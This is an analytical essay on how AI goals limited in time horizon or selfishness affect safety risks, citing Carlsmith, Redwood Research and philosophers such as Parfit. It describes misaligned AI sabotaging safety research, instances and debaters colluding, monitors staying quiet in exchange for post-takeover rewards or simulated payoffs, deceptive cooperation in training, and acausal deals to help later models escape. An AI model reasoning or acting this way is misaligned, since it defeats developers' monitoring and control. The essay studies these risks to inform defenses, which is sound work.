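Developers can influence how many agents would support an action through the way they assign work and reward. Redwood Research suggests giving reward-seeking agents small tasks, such as making one part of training more efficient on a limited budget, instead of one broad task such as advancing AI capabilities. The agents would then have less reward in common and less reason to pursue an ambitious plan together. The drawback is worse coordination, similar to the effect of bureaucracy in a large organization.

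Training during deployment could weaken both limits at once, depending on how developers calculate reward. If they score each action by its contribution to the success of the whole deployment, a reward-seeker may come to regard the deployment as one episode. All its actions would then work toward the same reward, and if the deployment lasted for months, the system would care about reward months away.

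### Harming later deployments

Carlsmith uses "early undermining" to mean a misaligned AI deliberately weakening human control before any AI could escape or take over. For example, the AI might produce safety research that it expects to fail in a way that later helps an AI takeover. The benefit usually comes after the present episode and goes to a different, later model. A system will therefore do this only if it cares about both that later time and that later model, and expects the benefit to outweigh the downside today.

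This is the same choice as whether A should help B in 30 days, and either limit is enough to rule out helping. Redwood Research bases its optimism on reward-seekers' short horizons, but selfishness would remove the motive to help equally well, even in a system that cared about the distant future.

Carlsmith gives the example of a model that could help another model escape two generations later. Suppose the first model wants a certain data structure to exist and expects the later one to want this too, because developers will train them in similar ways. The first model then has a reason to help, even if it has no influence on the later model's goals. But if each model values only the data structures it makes itself, the first gains nothing from the later one's success, even though their goals can be described in the same words. Similar training therefore gives the first model a reason to help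 only if both models learn the same impersonal goal, or if the first counts later models as part of itself.

Both limits also matter in Meinke's example of the model that sabotaged research into reward hacking. If it did so to help future instances get reward, it must have cared about other instances and about a future distant enough to include them. Because that motive requires both, we can't tell from this example how much the model would do for an instance running at the same time, or for its own reward next month.

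How much protection a short horizon gives depends on how quickly developers release new models. If a system cares only about the next 90 days and its successor is six months away, it gains nothing by making the successor less safe. If developers release a model every month, three generations fall within the same horizon. Carlsmith makes a similar point about escape: very fast AI progress could bring an opportunity to escape within the horizon of even a fairly impatient system. Faster releases don't change the incentives of a selfish system in this way, because the successor is still a different system.

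A little long-term concern can also matter a lot, because early sabotage may require sacrificing very little near-term reward. Suppose a system gives 98% of its weight to reward now and 2% to a distant, impersonal goal. If an act of sabotage loses 0.01 points now and adds 5 points to the distant goal, the weighted gain is 0.1 and the weighted loss is about 0.01. The net value is about 0.09, so the system does it. Redwood Research makes the same argument without numbers, and adds that the near-term part of the system may be too short-sighted to be deterred by the risk of developers catching it much later.

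Neither limit prevents harm that the system doesn't intend. A reward-seeker that does safety research will try to make its work look good to whoever grades it, and if the work is weak, the next model may be less safe. Carlsmith compares this to buggy software that impresses a naive supervisor, as opposed to software written to embezzle from the company. Redwood Research thinks this kind of unintended failure may be the main way in which reward-seekers and similar systems contribute to disaster. Safety research is harder to check than research that makes models more capable, so sloppy work probably harms safety research more.

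### Accepting an honest offer

Developers may be able to find out what a system wants through what Carlsmith and Redwood Research call an honest test. They put the system in a situation where showing its real goal is its best option, and tell it the truth about the situation. For instance, they might offer it full control over its own reward inside an isolated computer. Unlike a trap, this test doesn't depend on making the system believe that nobody is watching.

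The test works if the system believes the offer, the payment arrives within its horizon, and the payment is worth more to it than what it loses by revealing its goal. That loss depends on both limits. Suppose 1,000 instances of a model would each earn 1 point a day for the next 100 days. Developers offer one instance a single payment today if it reveals its goal, and tell it that they will then withdraw the whole model. The table shows how many points the payment must exceed for the instance to do better by accepting.

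| When developers withdraw the model | Near-term self-indexed | Near-term impersonal | Long-term self-indexed | Long-term impersonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 |
| Tomorrow | 0 | 0 | 99 | 99,000 |

If developers delay the withdrawal until tomorrow, both near-term types will accept almost any payment. The delay barely changes the payment the long-term types require. It matters most for the near-term impersonal type, because an immediate withdrawal would deprive the other 999 instances of a day's reward, which the system cares about. A developer who wants to identify such a system should therefore promise to wait until after its horizon, and keep that promise.

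The table also shows that a long horizon doesn't always make a system hide. An offer of 150 points would persuade the long-term self-indexed type not to hide, because it stands to lose only its own 100 points, but it would not persuade the long-term impersonal type. A self-indexed system is harder to persuade if it wants something that developers can't give it while withdrawing the system, such as continued influence in deployment.

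Developers also don't know what to offer a schemer. Computing power to use as it likes may be worth little to it if it wants something a computer can't produce or simulate. It may also hope to get far more by escaping. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that could make a dozen paperclips in training, or 10⁷⁰ if it took part in a successful takeover. Even if the model thought a takeover was very unlikely to succeed, developers couldn't offer it enough to outweigh that chance.

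Some systems will show their goals without being offered anything. Carlsmith describes a model that wants to follow its curiosity during the present episode, even when this means being dishonest or harmful. If developers give it the chance, it will follow its curiosity in front of them, although it knows it will get a negative reward and training may give its successors different goals. Its short horizon is enough to explain this, and it doesn't have to care about reward.

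If a system accepts an offer of payment, developers learn fairly little about whether it is selfish. A system whose goals are near-term but not selfish may spend the afternoon covering for its copies and still accept a small payment that evening. Refusal is also hard to interpret, because the system may not believe the offer. Redwood Research warns that training against the behaviour that a test reveals could teach the system to disbelieve the next test. If developers withdraw every model that accepts, they will be left using models that refused, which may be just as misaligned.

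### Whether a goal is cheap to satisfy

A system that already has what it wants gains little by taking power. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares this to hunger. Most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat, so societies try to make sure everyone can get food honestly. Developers could likewise give a system a high score on every task unless they catch it doing something dangerous.

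Each of the four types of system includes some goals that take few resources to satisfy and others that take many, so whether this works doesn't depend only on whether a system is short-sighted or selfish.

| Goal type | Cheap | Costly |
|---|---|---|
| Near-term self-indexed | A full score for me on this task | As much computing power as possible for me tonight |
| Near-term impersonal | An empty complaints queue tonight | As many paperclips as possible tonight |
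| Long-term self-indexed | One point for me every year | As much reward as possible for me, forever |
| Long-term impersonal | One particular file that somebody always keeps | As many paperclips as possible, ever |

Goals that are hard to satisfy always benefit from more resources, while easily satisfied ones reach a point where more resources add almost nothing. Carlsmith discusses this property as "ambition", though he finds the concept unclear. A system that wants between three and five paperclips by 5 p.m. can get more than 99% of what it wants without doing anything destructive. Both the deadline and the upper limit of five help. Redwood Research likewise lists reward-seekers' lack of ambition separately from their selfishness.

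The two limits still affect how much developers must provide, because they determine how many instances must be satisfied and for how long. If each instance needs 1 point a day, satisfying the 1,000 instances for 100 days takes 100,000 points, while satisfying one instance for one day takes 1. Developers can provide either amount if a point is just a number in a file, but they may not be able to provide even 1 point if it is a large share of a data centre.

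The time horizon matters more for whether the system trusts developers to keep paying it. Redwood Research proposes that developers look for a payment S that the system values about as much as a gamble with a 99% chance of the best cheap outcome it can think of and a 1% chance of a neutral outcome, such as an average score. If developers then pay S whenever the system seems to cooperate, it should try to take over only if its chance of success exceeds 0.99 times its confidence that they will keep paying.

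Suppose developers have a 5% chance each year of permanently stopping payment. A system that wants one payment this year has a 95% chance of getting it, so a takeover looks better only if its chance of success is above about 94%. A system that wants equal payments for 20 years can expect to receive only about 61% of them. If a successful takeover would secure them all, the threshold falls to about 60%. Even if the two systems' payments are equally cheap, the long-term system has more reason to take control of them.

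Self-indexicality matters more for finding out what to offer the system. Redwood Research's procedure assumes that developers can satisfy the system separately on each task, as they can if it wants reward only on the episode. They can then make different offers on different tasks and see which it accepts. But if every instance wants developers to store the model's weights permanently, developers can't honestly offer storage to some instances and withhold it from others, because the weights are either kept for all of them or for none. Developers would have to ask the model directly or use hypothetical choices, even though storage costs little.

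Once the part of a mixed goal that is easy to satisfy has been satisfied, a small, ambitious part may be left to guide nearly everything the system does. Satiating an influence-seeker carries the same risk. Redwood Research notes, however, that the easily satisfied part would still make the system very reluctant to be caught, since the system would then stop receiving what satisfies that part.

### Where "myopia" merges the arguments

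*Non-myopia stories* lists several dangers of a model that isn't myopic. The model might behave well so that training changes it less, or avoid behaviour that it doesn't want training to reinforce. Both need a long horizon. Models might also collude in debate, a proposed safety method in which two AI systems argue against each other. *Non-myopia stories* compares repeated debates to a prisoner's dilemma in which non-myopic debaters could cooperate.

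Suppose each debater can either expose or overlook the other's mistakes. If both expose them, each gets 1 point, and if both overlook them, each gets 2. If only one exposes the other's mistakes, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A selfish debater that cares only about this debate does better by exposing mistakes, whatever the other does. A debater that wants as many points as possible for both does better by overlooking them, because the total rises from 3 to 4 if the other also overlooks them, and from 2 to 3 if it doesn't. This debater colludes even if there is only one debate.

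Selfish debaters could also collude, but they would need to expect more debates. If each overlooks mistakes only for as long as the other does, overlooking them in three debates earns 6 points, while exposing them from the start earns 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. So debaters could collude either because they care about each other or because they care about their own future. The definition in *Non-myopia stories*, which refers to the episode, excludes both motives. But a developer who takes "myopic" to mean short-sighted, and so gives the debaters a short horizon, excludes only the second.

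Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, by contrast, argues that selfishness makes collusion less likely and that short-sightedness makes early undermining less likely. It links the two points with the word "relatedly", which seems right, since training on short episodes with separate rewards could produce both limits. But the terms are still not entirely settled, as the essay also calls the motivations of the whole family of fitness-seeking AIs "myopic". Redwood Research's earlier essay describes a system that cares about the return on a single action as more myopic than one that cares about the episode, even though that return may include rewards that arrive much later.

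Using one word for both limits is defensible when episodes are short and isolated, because all four types then behave alike. In 2019, much of the discussion concerned systems that answered one question at a time, so a single word for "cares only about this episode" was convenient and did little harm.

The defence fails once developers use the system under other conditions, even if its goal hasn't changed since training. Isolated training hides the differences between the four types' goals without removing them. If developers then put many instances to work on the same code, a near-term impersonal system has others to help. If they give each instance a lasting memory, a long-term self-indexed system has a future to protect.

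A system whose goals don't extend beyond the episode is myopic by the definition in *Non-myopia stories*, even if the episode lasts six months. Myopia in this sense does not rule out collusion or a takeover in that time.

Even a short episode may not guarantee a short horizon. Carlsmith describes a model that cares about its reward for one limited piece of work and wants the number recorded in the database for that reward never to change. The model would have a reason to gain power and keep it indefinitely, to prevent anyone from editing the number, even if the work took ten minutes and it cared about nobody else's reward.

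## How trade and uncertainty can cancel either limit

A system can have a limited goal and still behave as if the limit weren't there. A selfish instance will help others if they give it something in return, and a system that cares only about today will prepare for tomorrow if doing so benefits it today. This can also happen without trade, if a system thinks that similar systems will choose as it does, or if it isn't sure who it is or what day it is. In all these cases, the zeros in the two-weight formula stay at 0, but the system gets more of what it cares about by helping others or preparing for later.

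### Payment today for something tomorrow

The stamp collector in *Non-myopia stories* cares only about the stamps it collects today. If someone offers it stamps today on the condition that it can credibly ensure they will receive money tomorrow, it will take steps to make sure the money arrives, even though it doesn't care what happens tomorrow.

The trade works only if the collector can commit itself to paying later. Suppose a seller offers 10 stamps, and setting up the payment takes time in which the collector could have found 1 stamp elsewhere. If the collector can schedule a bank transfer that nobody can cancel, it gains a net 9 stamps. If it can only promise to pay, the decision falls to tomorrow's collector, which gains nothing by paying for yesterday's stamps, so a seller who understands this will refuse the promise.

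Trade can also cancel the effect of self-interest, without any delay. In the three favours example, a selfish instance A refused to give up 1 point so that B could have 5 today. If B gives A 2 points in return, A gains 1 and B gains 3. Selfish instances can therefore keep working together if they can compensate one another before their horizon.

A short horizon still protects developers if the reward in a trade comes later. Redwood Research considers an instance that is trying to take over while another instance monitors it. Once in control, the first instance could reward the monitor for having kept quiet. This would take almost none of its resources, so the monitor might expect the reward without any explicit offer. That gives a selfish monitor a reason to keep quiet if it has a long horizon, but not if it cares only about today. Redwood Research suggests that developers could also delete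 the record of each monitoring run so that nobody can train on it later.

Whoever gives a system what it wants in exchange for its help uses its abilities for their own goal, which may have neither limit. Redwood Research warns in its later essay on fitness-seeking systems that many of these systems are satisfied with so little that people or other AI systems seeking power could easily win them over, perhaps without infiltrating the developer's organization.

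Developers can use this too. Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* proposes a way to get long-term forecasts from a model that cares only about rewards it will receive soon. Suppose a question will take a year to resolve and the model's horizon is slightly over a month. Each month, developers ask the model what it will predict the following month, then score its answer against that next prediction to set its reward. They score only the last prediction against the actual outcome. Every reward arrives within the model's horizon, even though the first forecast concerns an event a year away.

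### The button game

In the button game from *Open Problems with Myopia*, pressing the button gives an agent +1 reward in the current episode and −10 in the next. Suppose each episode has a different agent, which cares only about its own reward in that episode. Pressing adds 1 to the current agent's reward whatever the previous agent did, so it seems every agent should press.

If they all press, each gets 1 point from its own press and loses 10 from its predecessor's, for a total of −9. If they all refrain, each gets 0. An agent that is sure its predecessor reasoned exactly as it does will therefore compare −9 with 0 and refrain. Its choice is evidence of what the predecessor did, but not a cause, because the predecessor has already acted. Cooperating for this reason is called superrationality. A deal that agents reach through such reasoning, without any contact with each other, is a form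 of acausal trade.

The agents don't have to be exact copies. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance that its predecessor pressed if the agent itself presses, and a 40% chance if the agent refrains. Pressing then has an expected value of 1 − 6 = −5 points and refraining has −4, so the agent refrains. It will do so whenever the first probability exceeds the second by more than 10 percentage points.

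The first agent has no predecessor, so it gains nothing by refraining. *Non-myopia stories* notes the same problem for a series of daily stamp collectors that each prepare stamps for the next day, but adds that the first collector might take part anyway because it can't rule out earlier ones. In the button game, an agent that expects any predecessor to choose as it does should refrain unless it is more than 90% sure of being first. If all the agents know their positions, they could all end up pressing. The first agent presses, so the second learns nothing about the first from its own choice and presses too, and the same reasoning applies to each later agent.

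Superrationality can cancel either limit. The button game doesn't show which one it cancels, because the agent that benefits is both later and someone else. Suppose two selfish instances are working side by side, and each can give up 1 point to give the other 5 today. If they reason alike, both gain 4 by helping, even if neither considers the future. Now suppose a single instance runs for weeks but cares each day only about that day. It can give up 1 point today to have 5 more tomorrow, and its reason for doing so is that it presumably reasoned the same way yesterday and gave up a point for today. Its short horizon then has no effect, and no other agent is involved.

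*Open Problems with Myopia* uses not pressing the button as a stand-in for deception, since a deceptive system gives up reward now to get more later. It is less clear what a real system would gain from cooperating with its predecessors this way. The post suggests it might gain continued existence, because a system that fails to deceive may undergo a large update, or a small chance of deployment, which the system might value enormously.

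In another version of the game, a "STOP" button gives the current agent 1 point and ends the game, while a "DEFERENCE" button takes 1 point from it and gives the previous agent 10. Even an agent that already exists may have reason to defer, because it might be a simulation that the previous agent is running to decide whether to let it exist. In that case, deferring improves its chances of existing. Philosophers call this kind of problem a counterfactual mugging. It overcomes self-interest, but the length of the agent's horizon makes no difference because the agent that benefits is an earlier one. A deployed model might similarly defer to the values of earlier versions because it suspects that it would not otherwise exist.

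### Not knowing who you are, or what day it is

*Open Problems with Myopia* also describes a version in which pressing still gives +1 now but takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that knows it is at step 5 will press. An agent that doesn't know its step might be past step 1,000 and lose 10 points, so it presses only if it thinks the chance of this is below 10%. At 5%, pressing is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points, and at 20% it is worth 1 − 2 = −1. This agent doesn't need to think that anyone else reasons as it does, because it refrains only to avoid its own loss.

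Each step has a different agent, so an agent that doesn't know its step is uncertain about both who it is and when it is acting. Two more buttons separate these two kinds of uncertainty. The first gives 1 point to the instance that presses it and takes 10 points from instance B, both today. The second also gives the presser 1 point today, but takes 10 points from that same instance on the 30th of the month. The instance will run all month, and the near-term types have a horizon of one day. The table shows the value of pressing each button.

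| Goal type | First button, knows it is A | First button, 20% chance it is B | Second button, knows it is the 10th | Second button, 20% chance it is the 30th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term self-indexed | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Near-term impersonal | −9 | −9 | +1 | −1 |
| Long-term self-indexed | +1 | −1 | −9 | −9 |
| Long-term impersonal | −9 | −9 | −9 | −9 |

When a system doesn't know which instance it is, its choice changes only if it is self-indexed. It then protects B, as an impersonal system would. When a system doesn't know the date, its choice changes only if it is near-term. It then avoids a loss on the 30th, as a long-term system would.

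The second result applies to a moving horizon. A system with a fixed deadline of midnight on the 20th knows that a loss on the 30th doesn't count, even if it doesn't know the date. The date would matter if the loss came a fixed time after the press, say ten days later, because the system would then need to know whether the loss came before the deadline.

Real systems may well be unsure of their situation. *Open Problems with Myopia* suggests that a system that can't tell whether it is in training or deployment might behave deceptively because it expects to gain more than it would lose. Redwood Research also mentions a more speculative possibility, raised by Carlsmith, that a short-sighted system believes it may be in a simulation. Its creator would be a future AI that has already taken over and wants to reward systems that help with takeovers. Suppose a monitor would get 1 point for an honest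 report, but thinks there is a 2% chance that it is in such a simulation, where it would immediately get 100 points for keeping quiet. It expects about 1 point from reporting and 2 from silence. The monitor's short horizon protected developers when the reward came after the takeover, but it doesn't protect them when the reward is immediate.

### A prisoner's dilemma with swapped actions

Uncertainty can also make selfish agents cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. In the example from *Open Problems with Myopia*, Alice and Bob each choose whether to cooperate or defect, with these rewards (Alice's first):

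| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Alice defects | 2, −1 | −1, −1 |

If Bob cooperates, Alice gets more by defecting. If Bob defects, she gets −1 whatever she does. So she never does worse by defecting, and the same is true of Bob.

Now suppose there is a 50% chance that their actions are the wrong way round, so that Alice's reward depends on what Bob tried to do as if she had done it, and vice versa. If Alice defects and Bob cooperates, each has an equal chance of getting 2 or −1, which averages 0.5. The expected rewards become:

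| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Alice defects | 0.5, 0.5 | −1, −1 |

Alice now does better by cooperating whatever Bob does. This is true for any chance of a swap above one-third, not just 50%. If the chance is q and Bob cooperates, defecting gives Alice 2(1 − q) − q = 2 − 3q points, which is less than the 1 point she gets by cooperating when q is above one-third. If Bob defects, any chance of a swap makes cooperating better.

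Alice and Bob are selfish, and the swap redirects their self-interest. The post describes them as myopic, and a footnote explains that defection intuitively seems the more myopic choice. But both players move once and get their rewards at the same time, so neither has any later rewards to ignore. Players who wanted the highest total reward would cooperate even in the original game. The post's comparison with the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance" also concerns self-interest. Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of a society without knowing what position they would have in it, which gives even selfish people a reason to look after everyone.

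### Whether training removes this cooperation

An agent that doesn't press the button gives up a point in its own episode, so a policy gradient reinforces pressing, as it did with the favours between A and B. *Non-myopia stories* concludes that myopic training selects against acausal trades that lower short-term reward, with two exceptions. A model that is no longer in training won't change, and training will reinforce a trade that increases the model's reward, for example by making the model deceptively well behaved.

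A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* argues that policy gradients give reward-seeking agents an incentive to defect in prisoner's dilemmas, counterfactual muggings and Parfit's hitchhiker. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver will rescue a stranded traveller only if the driver predicts that the traveller will pay after reaching town, when the traveller no longer gains anything by paying. The commenter expects reward-seeking agents not to collude if developers train them in sufficiently similar multi-agent environments. Selection between whole models, as in the population-based training that Krueger and colleagues studied, could bring some collusion back.

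Experiments with several learners partly support this. According to *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), early attempts to train small neural networks together in social dilemmas, without any special method, produced greedy strategies. In a different approach, opponent shaping, each agent accounts for the fact that the others are learning too and tries to steer what they learn. The first opponent-shaping algorithm, LOLA, can find tit-for-tat in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. As with the selfish debaters, this works only if the players care about later rounds, so it overcomes self-interest but not a short horizon.

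Training is less likely to remove the effects of uncertainty. If developers actually swapped Alice's and Bob's actions half the time, cooperating would earn Alice more reward, so training would reinforce it. But if an agent only imagined that it might be past step 1,000, it would lose a point each time it refrained, so training would discourage refraining. The reader is most worried about systems that try to please whoever might be simulating them. The simulator would probably want the same behaviour in training as the developers reward, so training would have little or nothing to correct.

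Even where training favours defection, giving a very small weight to other actions' reward could be enough to restore cooperation. Redwood Research considers a system that chooses each action only for that action's own reward, and whose actions could together take control of the reward system. The last actions could receive all the reward, so the system has no reason to contribute earlier unless it expects the earlier actions to be rewarded afterwards. In theory, reinforcement learning selects against rewarding them afterwards. But a system with full control of its rewards would give up very little by doing so. If it must give up 0.001 points to give an earlier action 100, it will do so as long as its weight on that action is above 0.00001. Such a tiny weight would be very hard to detect, let alone train away. Redwood Research also notes that this kind of collusion could fail because each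 action carries its own risk of getting caught, so the system may leave the dangerous part to other actions.

### Making the agent reason less cleverly

Another response is to restrict how a system makes decisions. *Open Problems with Myopia* proposes looking for a "dumb decision theory" under which a system would ignore these reasons to cooperate. The paper lists five requirements for such a theory and compares them with causal decision theory, under which an agent chooses the action that causes the best outcome.

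| What the agent should do | Does causal decision theory ensure it? |
|---|---|
| Defect against its copies, and take both boxes in Newcomb's problem | Yes |
| Try to cheat on acausal deals, and be unable to commit in advance | Yes |
| Never reason about which agent it might be | Perhaps |
| Never accept a counterfactual mugging | Yes |
| Never turn itself into an agent that breaks these rules, or create one | No |

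A causal decision theorist fails the last requirement because agents that can make such deals often end up better off, so it has a reason to become that kind of agent. This is less of a problem with a near-term self-indexed goal, since the change must then benefit the agent itself within its time horizon.

The third requirement is the hardest to pin down. The post's proposal requires the agent always to think it knows who it is, but one reader objected that an agent could be quite certain it was in a simulation. The agent would need a more specific belief, roughly that it is on an original planet and that no other intelligence arranged for its creators to exist. The reader doubted that developers can shape a system's beliefs so precisely. Another idea is for the agent to act only on its most probable hypothesis. An agent that saw a 20% chance of being past step 1,000 would then press the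 button, but one that saw a 60% chance would still refrain.

The same reader felt "a sense of doom" at relying on systems that are cleverer than people in many ways and deliberately stupid in others. The reply was that such an agent isn't necessarily stupid, and might think that agents that make acausal deals are giving up utility for nothing.

Causal decision theory also doesn't stop a system from planning ahead through ordinary cause and effect. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021) proposes to prevent this by changing what the agent believes it can influence. When an agent using LCDT ("lonely" causal decision theory) makes a decision, it assumes that its action has no effect on any other agent's decisions or on its own later ones.

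In one of the proposal's test problems, an agent can't tell whether it is in training or deployment. If it defects in training, it gets 1 point and the game ends. If it cooperates, it moves on to deployment and forgets that it was in training. Defecting in deployment earns 4 points. With one training step and one deployment step, an agent that always defects gets 1 point, but one that defects with probability 5/8 at each step averages 5/8 + (3/8 × 5/8 × 4), or about 1.56. (The proposal mentions a probability of one-third, which is the answer to the classic version of the puzzle, with different payoffs.) An agent using the better strategy sometimes cooperates in training, which hides its intentions. An LCDT agent assumes that it can't influence the overseer in training, so it considers only deployment, where defecting earns points. It therefore always defects, and developers can catch it in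 training.

LCDT would block ordinary trade as well. Since the agent doesn't believe that its work affects anyone's decision to pay, an offer of payment gives it no reason to work. It also loses a lot of ability. For example, it couldn't ask a person to open a door, because it would expect the request to make no difference. The proposal is therefore to use LCDT agents mainly to simulate other systems. LCDT also depends on the agent recognizing which parts of the world are agents. If it models a person as a collection of mechanisms, none of which is an agent, LCDT doesn't stop it from deceiving that person.

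LCDT would not change Alice's choice in the swapped game either. Her action affects her own reward through a chance event that involves no other agent's decision, so she would still cooperate.

### Deals between systems that never meet

Some stories of AI takeover rely on cooperation between systems with different goals. In one version of Carlsmith's backdoor example, GPT-6 helps GPT-8 escape, and in return GPT-8 uses some of the power it gains to advance GPT-6's goals. GPT-8 may not exist when GPT-6 has to decide, so the two may be unable to negotiate. Once GPT-8 has escaped, it could break the deal, just as the traveller who has reached town could refuse to pay.

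Carlsmith reports two ways around this suggested by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. First, GPT-6 might predict whether GPT-8 will repay it, and GPT-8 might repay because it understands that its own escape depended on this prediction. Second, systems that do meet could inspect each other directly. For example, a system that wants staples could bury a commitment in its code to share power with one that wants paperclips, and the other system could verify that commitment.

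Carlsmith thinks these possibilities deserve serious attention but doubts that they will be easy for the first systems that matter. For the inspection to work with neural networks like today's, one system would have to rewrite its own weights in the right way, and the other would have to read the commitment in them. They would probably also have to keep the necessary progress in understanding neural networks hidden from people. Carlsmith finds the first two requirements especially demanding for systems only somewhat more capable than humans, and thinks Yudkowsky has far more powerful ones in mind. People would also start with many forms of power, so it isn't obvious that every AI system would choose to side against them.

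Even if GPT-6 could rely on GPT-8 to return the favor, the deal would attract it only if it cared about the long term, because GPT-8 can't return the favor until it has taken over. That would be too late for a system that cares only about tonight.

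## Whether a goal limited in only one way survives reflection

It is unclear why a system that cares only about itself should care about itself next year, or why one that cares about everyone should do so only until tonight. Philosophers have long asked people the first of these questions, and AI researchers have begun to ask what a system would do if it considered such questions about its own goals.

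The answers could support three different conclusions about a goal with only one of the two limits. It might be irrational, meaning that whoever holds it is making a mistake. It might be unstable, meaning that its holder tends to end up with some other goal. Or it might be impossible for anyone to hold. Only impossibility would show that the two limits are one property. People can hold an irrational goal all their lives, and a rational goal can be unstable if something keeps changing it.

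### Sidgwick's question

The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick compared two principles. Rational benevolence requires each person to aim for the greatest total happiness, no matter whose it is. Prudence requires each person to aim for their own greatest happiness over their whole life. An egoist can challenge benevolence by asking why he should give up his own happiness for someone else's. Sidgwick replied that the egoist faces a similar challenge: "Why should I sacrifice a present pleasure for a greater one in the future?" Parfit quotes the full passage in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

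Parfit finds two arguments in this passage. The first depends on what a person is. If David Hume was right that there is no lasting self, only a series of connected feelings, it is unclear why one part of the series should care more about another part than about a stranger. Sidgwick thought Hume was wrong, which may be why he didn't pursue this argument. The second doesn't depend on any view of the self. If an egoist may give special status to one person, himself, why not to one time, the present?

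In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel used the same parallel to argue in the opposite direction. Prudent people see the present as one time among others that are equally real, so a pain they will feel tomorrow gives them a reason to act today. Nagel argued that altruism likewise comes from seeing oneself as one person among others who are equally real. On this view, someone with a long-term selfish goal has applied this reasoning to times but not to people. Parfit reports that Nagel later accepted that some reasons belong to one person alone.

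### Parfit's attack from two sides

Parfit argues against the self-interest theory, which holds that each person has most reason to do whatever would be best for them over their whole life, and that acting in a way they know would be worse for them is irrational. He compares it with two rival theories.

| Theory | Gives special status to one person? | Gives special status to one time? |
|---|---|---|
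| Impartial benevolence | No | No |
| Self-interest theory | Yes, the agent | No |
| Present-aim theory | Yes, the agent | Yes, the time of acting |

According to the present-aim theory, what I have most reason to do now depends on what I want or value now. Parfit's argument that the self-interest theory is an unstable hybrid of the other two runs roughly as follows:

1. The self-interest theory needs reasons that belong to one person alone. If my future pain gave everyone the same reason to act, everyone would have equal reason to look after everyone, and impartial benevolence would win.
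2. A defender of the theory may also claim that a reason's force extends over time, so that if I will have a reason next year, I already have it now.
3. "Now" picks out a time in the same way that "I" picks out a person, and anyone deciding how to act is asking "What shall I do now?"
4. So if a reason can hold for one person alone, it can hold for that person at one time alone.
5. If reasons can be relative in this way, their force need not extend over time, which favours the present-aim theory. If they can't, impartial benevolence wins.

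Parfit concedes that the analogy is only formal, since times are not much like people. But he thinks similar considerations make it reasonable to favour both oneself and the present. Someone with a ghastly job to do may wish somebody else were doing it, or that they weren't doing it now. My own feelings affect me more directly than yours do, and what I feel now affects me now more directly than what I will feel next year.

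Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that a long-term selfish goal is irrational. Parfit is attacking the claim that everyone *must* put their own long-term interests first. If I want my whole life to go well, the present-aim theory gives me no reason to stop wanting it. Parfit describes a version of the theory that requires us to care equally about every part of our own future, though it doesn't require this to be our strongest concern. In *Rationality and Time* (1984), he notes that most people who reject the self-interest theory still think we shouldn't postpone a pain if we know the delay will make it much worse.

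The argument also does not push a selfish system towards caring only about today. The goal of a near-term self-indexed system resembles what Parfit calls the "Egoism of the Present", which he distinguishes sharply from the present-aim theory. Someone can act on their present aims even if those aims are not about the present. Suppose I am in agony that will end for good in one minute. I can press a button to end it immediately, but then it will return within minutes and last for fifty years. If only my present state of mind matters, as the Egoism of the Present holds, I should press the button. Parfit calls this view absurd.

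Parfit also considers the word "here", but decides he can leave it out of his argument because a person can't be in two places at once. If a person could, "What shall I do now?" would not be specific enough. An AI model that thinks of itself as its weights may be running in thousands of places at once, so it faces this problem. If favouring oneself raises the question of why one shouldn't favour the present, it also raises the question of why this model shouldn't favour the instance doing the thinking.

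### Is there anything special about "I" or "now"?

The philosopher Caspar Hare compared the two kinds of favouritism in *Self-Bias, Time-Bias, and the Metaphysics of Self and Time* (2007). Hare notes on his website that the paper became the first section of a 2009 book. Ned Markosian explains the problem the book addresses in his review, *Are You Special?*. Most of us would rather a stranger were scalded by boiling water than be scalded ourselves. We would also rather a pain were in the past than in the future, or in the distant future than the near future. Yet we also want the world to contain less pain overall, and these preferences can conflict. For example, someone might prefer several strangers to be scalded in their place, even though that means more pain.

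One way to remove the conflict for time is the A-theory, on which only one moment is really the present. Present pain could then be worse than past or future pain, so a preference about when pain happens could also be a preference for a better world. Hare proposes a similar view about people, egocentric presentism, on which one person's experiences are present absolutely, not just present to that person. Hare thinks each of us can reasonably believe we are that person. If I am that person, my pain is worse than a stranger's, and my selfishness no longer conflicts with wanting the best outcome.

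Markosian is not persuaded, arguing that wanting one's preferences to agree is a poor reason to accept a theory of what exists, and that most people live quite happily with conflicting preferences. Markosian also asks why the special property would belong to one particular person's experiences, and sees no good answer.

Many philosophers, known as A-theorists, accept that the present is special, but few accept that any one person is. If they are right, favouring the present has a justification that doesn't carry over to favouring oneself, and a near-term impersonal goal would be easier to defend than a long-term selfish one. Conitzer (2020) argues that A-theorists should also accept a special self, because the main arguments for a special present work better as arguments for both, and the main arguments against the A-theory fail against the combined view. This dispute affects only whether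 such goals are justified, since training could produce either goal whichever theory is true.

### Who gets compensated

The philosopher David Brink has defended the self-interest theory by arguing that sacrificing for your own future differs from sacrificing for someone else. If I have a painful operation today and am healthier next year, I get the benefit myself, but if I suffer so that you will be healthier, I get nothing back unless you repay me. Similarly, in the three favours, instance A got its point back in 30 days only if the favour went to its own later self. This gives someone who cares only about themselves a good reason to reject step 4 of Parfit's argument.

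A critic can answer that the compensation comes too late for the self that made the sacrifice. Brink replies that a momentary self is the wrong thing to consider, because making and carrying out plans takes time, and only a lasting person can do it. Parfit also doubts that "me-now" can have interests of its own. This seems right for people but less decisive for AI. An instance that runs for ten minutes lasts long enough to plan and act, yet it won't exist in 30 days to receive anything. If the self is the weights instead, points for another instance today compensate it just as well as points next month. Compensation then no longer distinguishes between people and times, because the same self receives the points in both cases.

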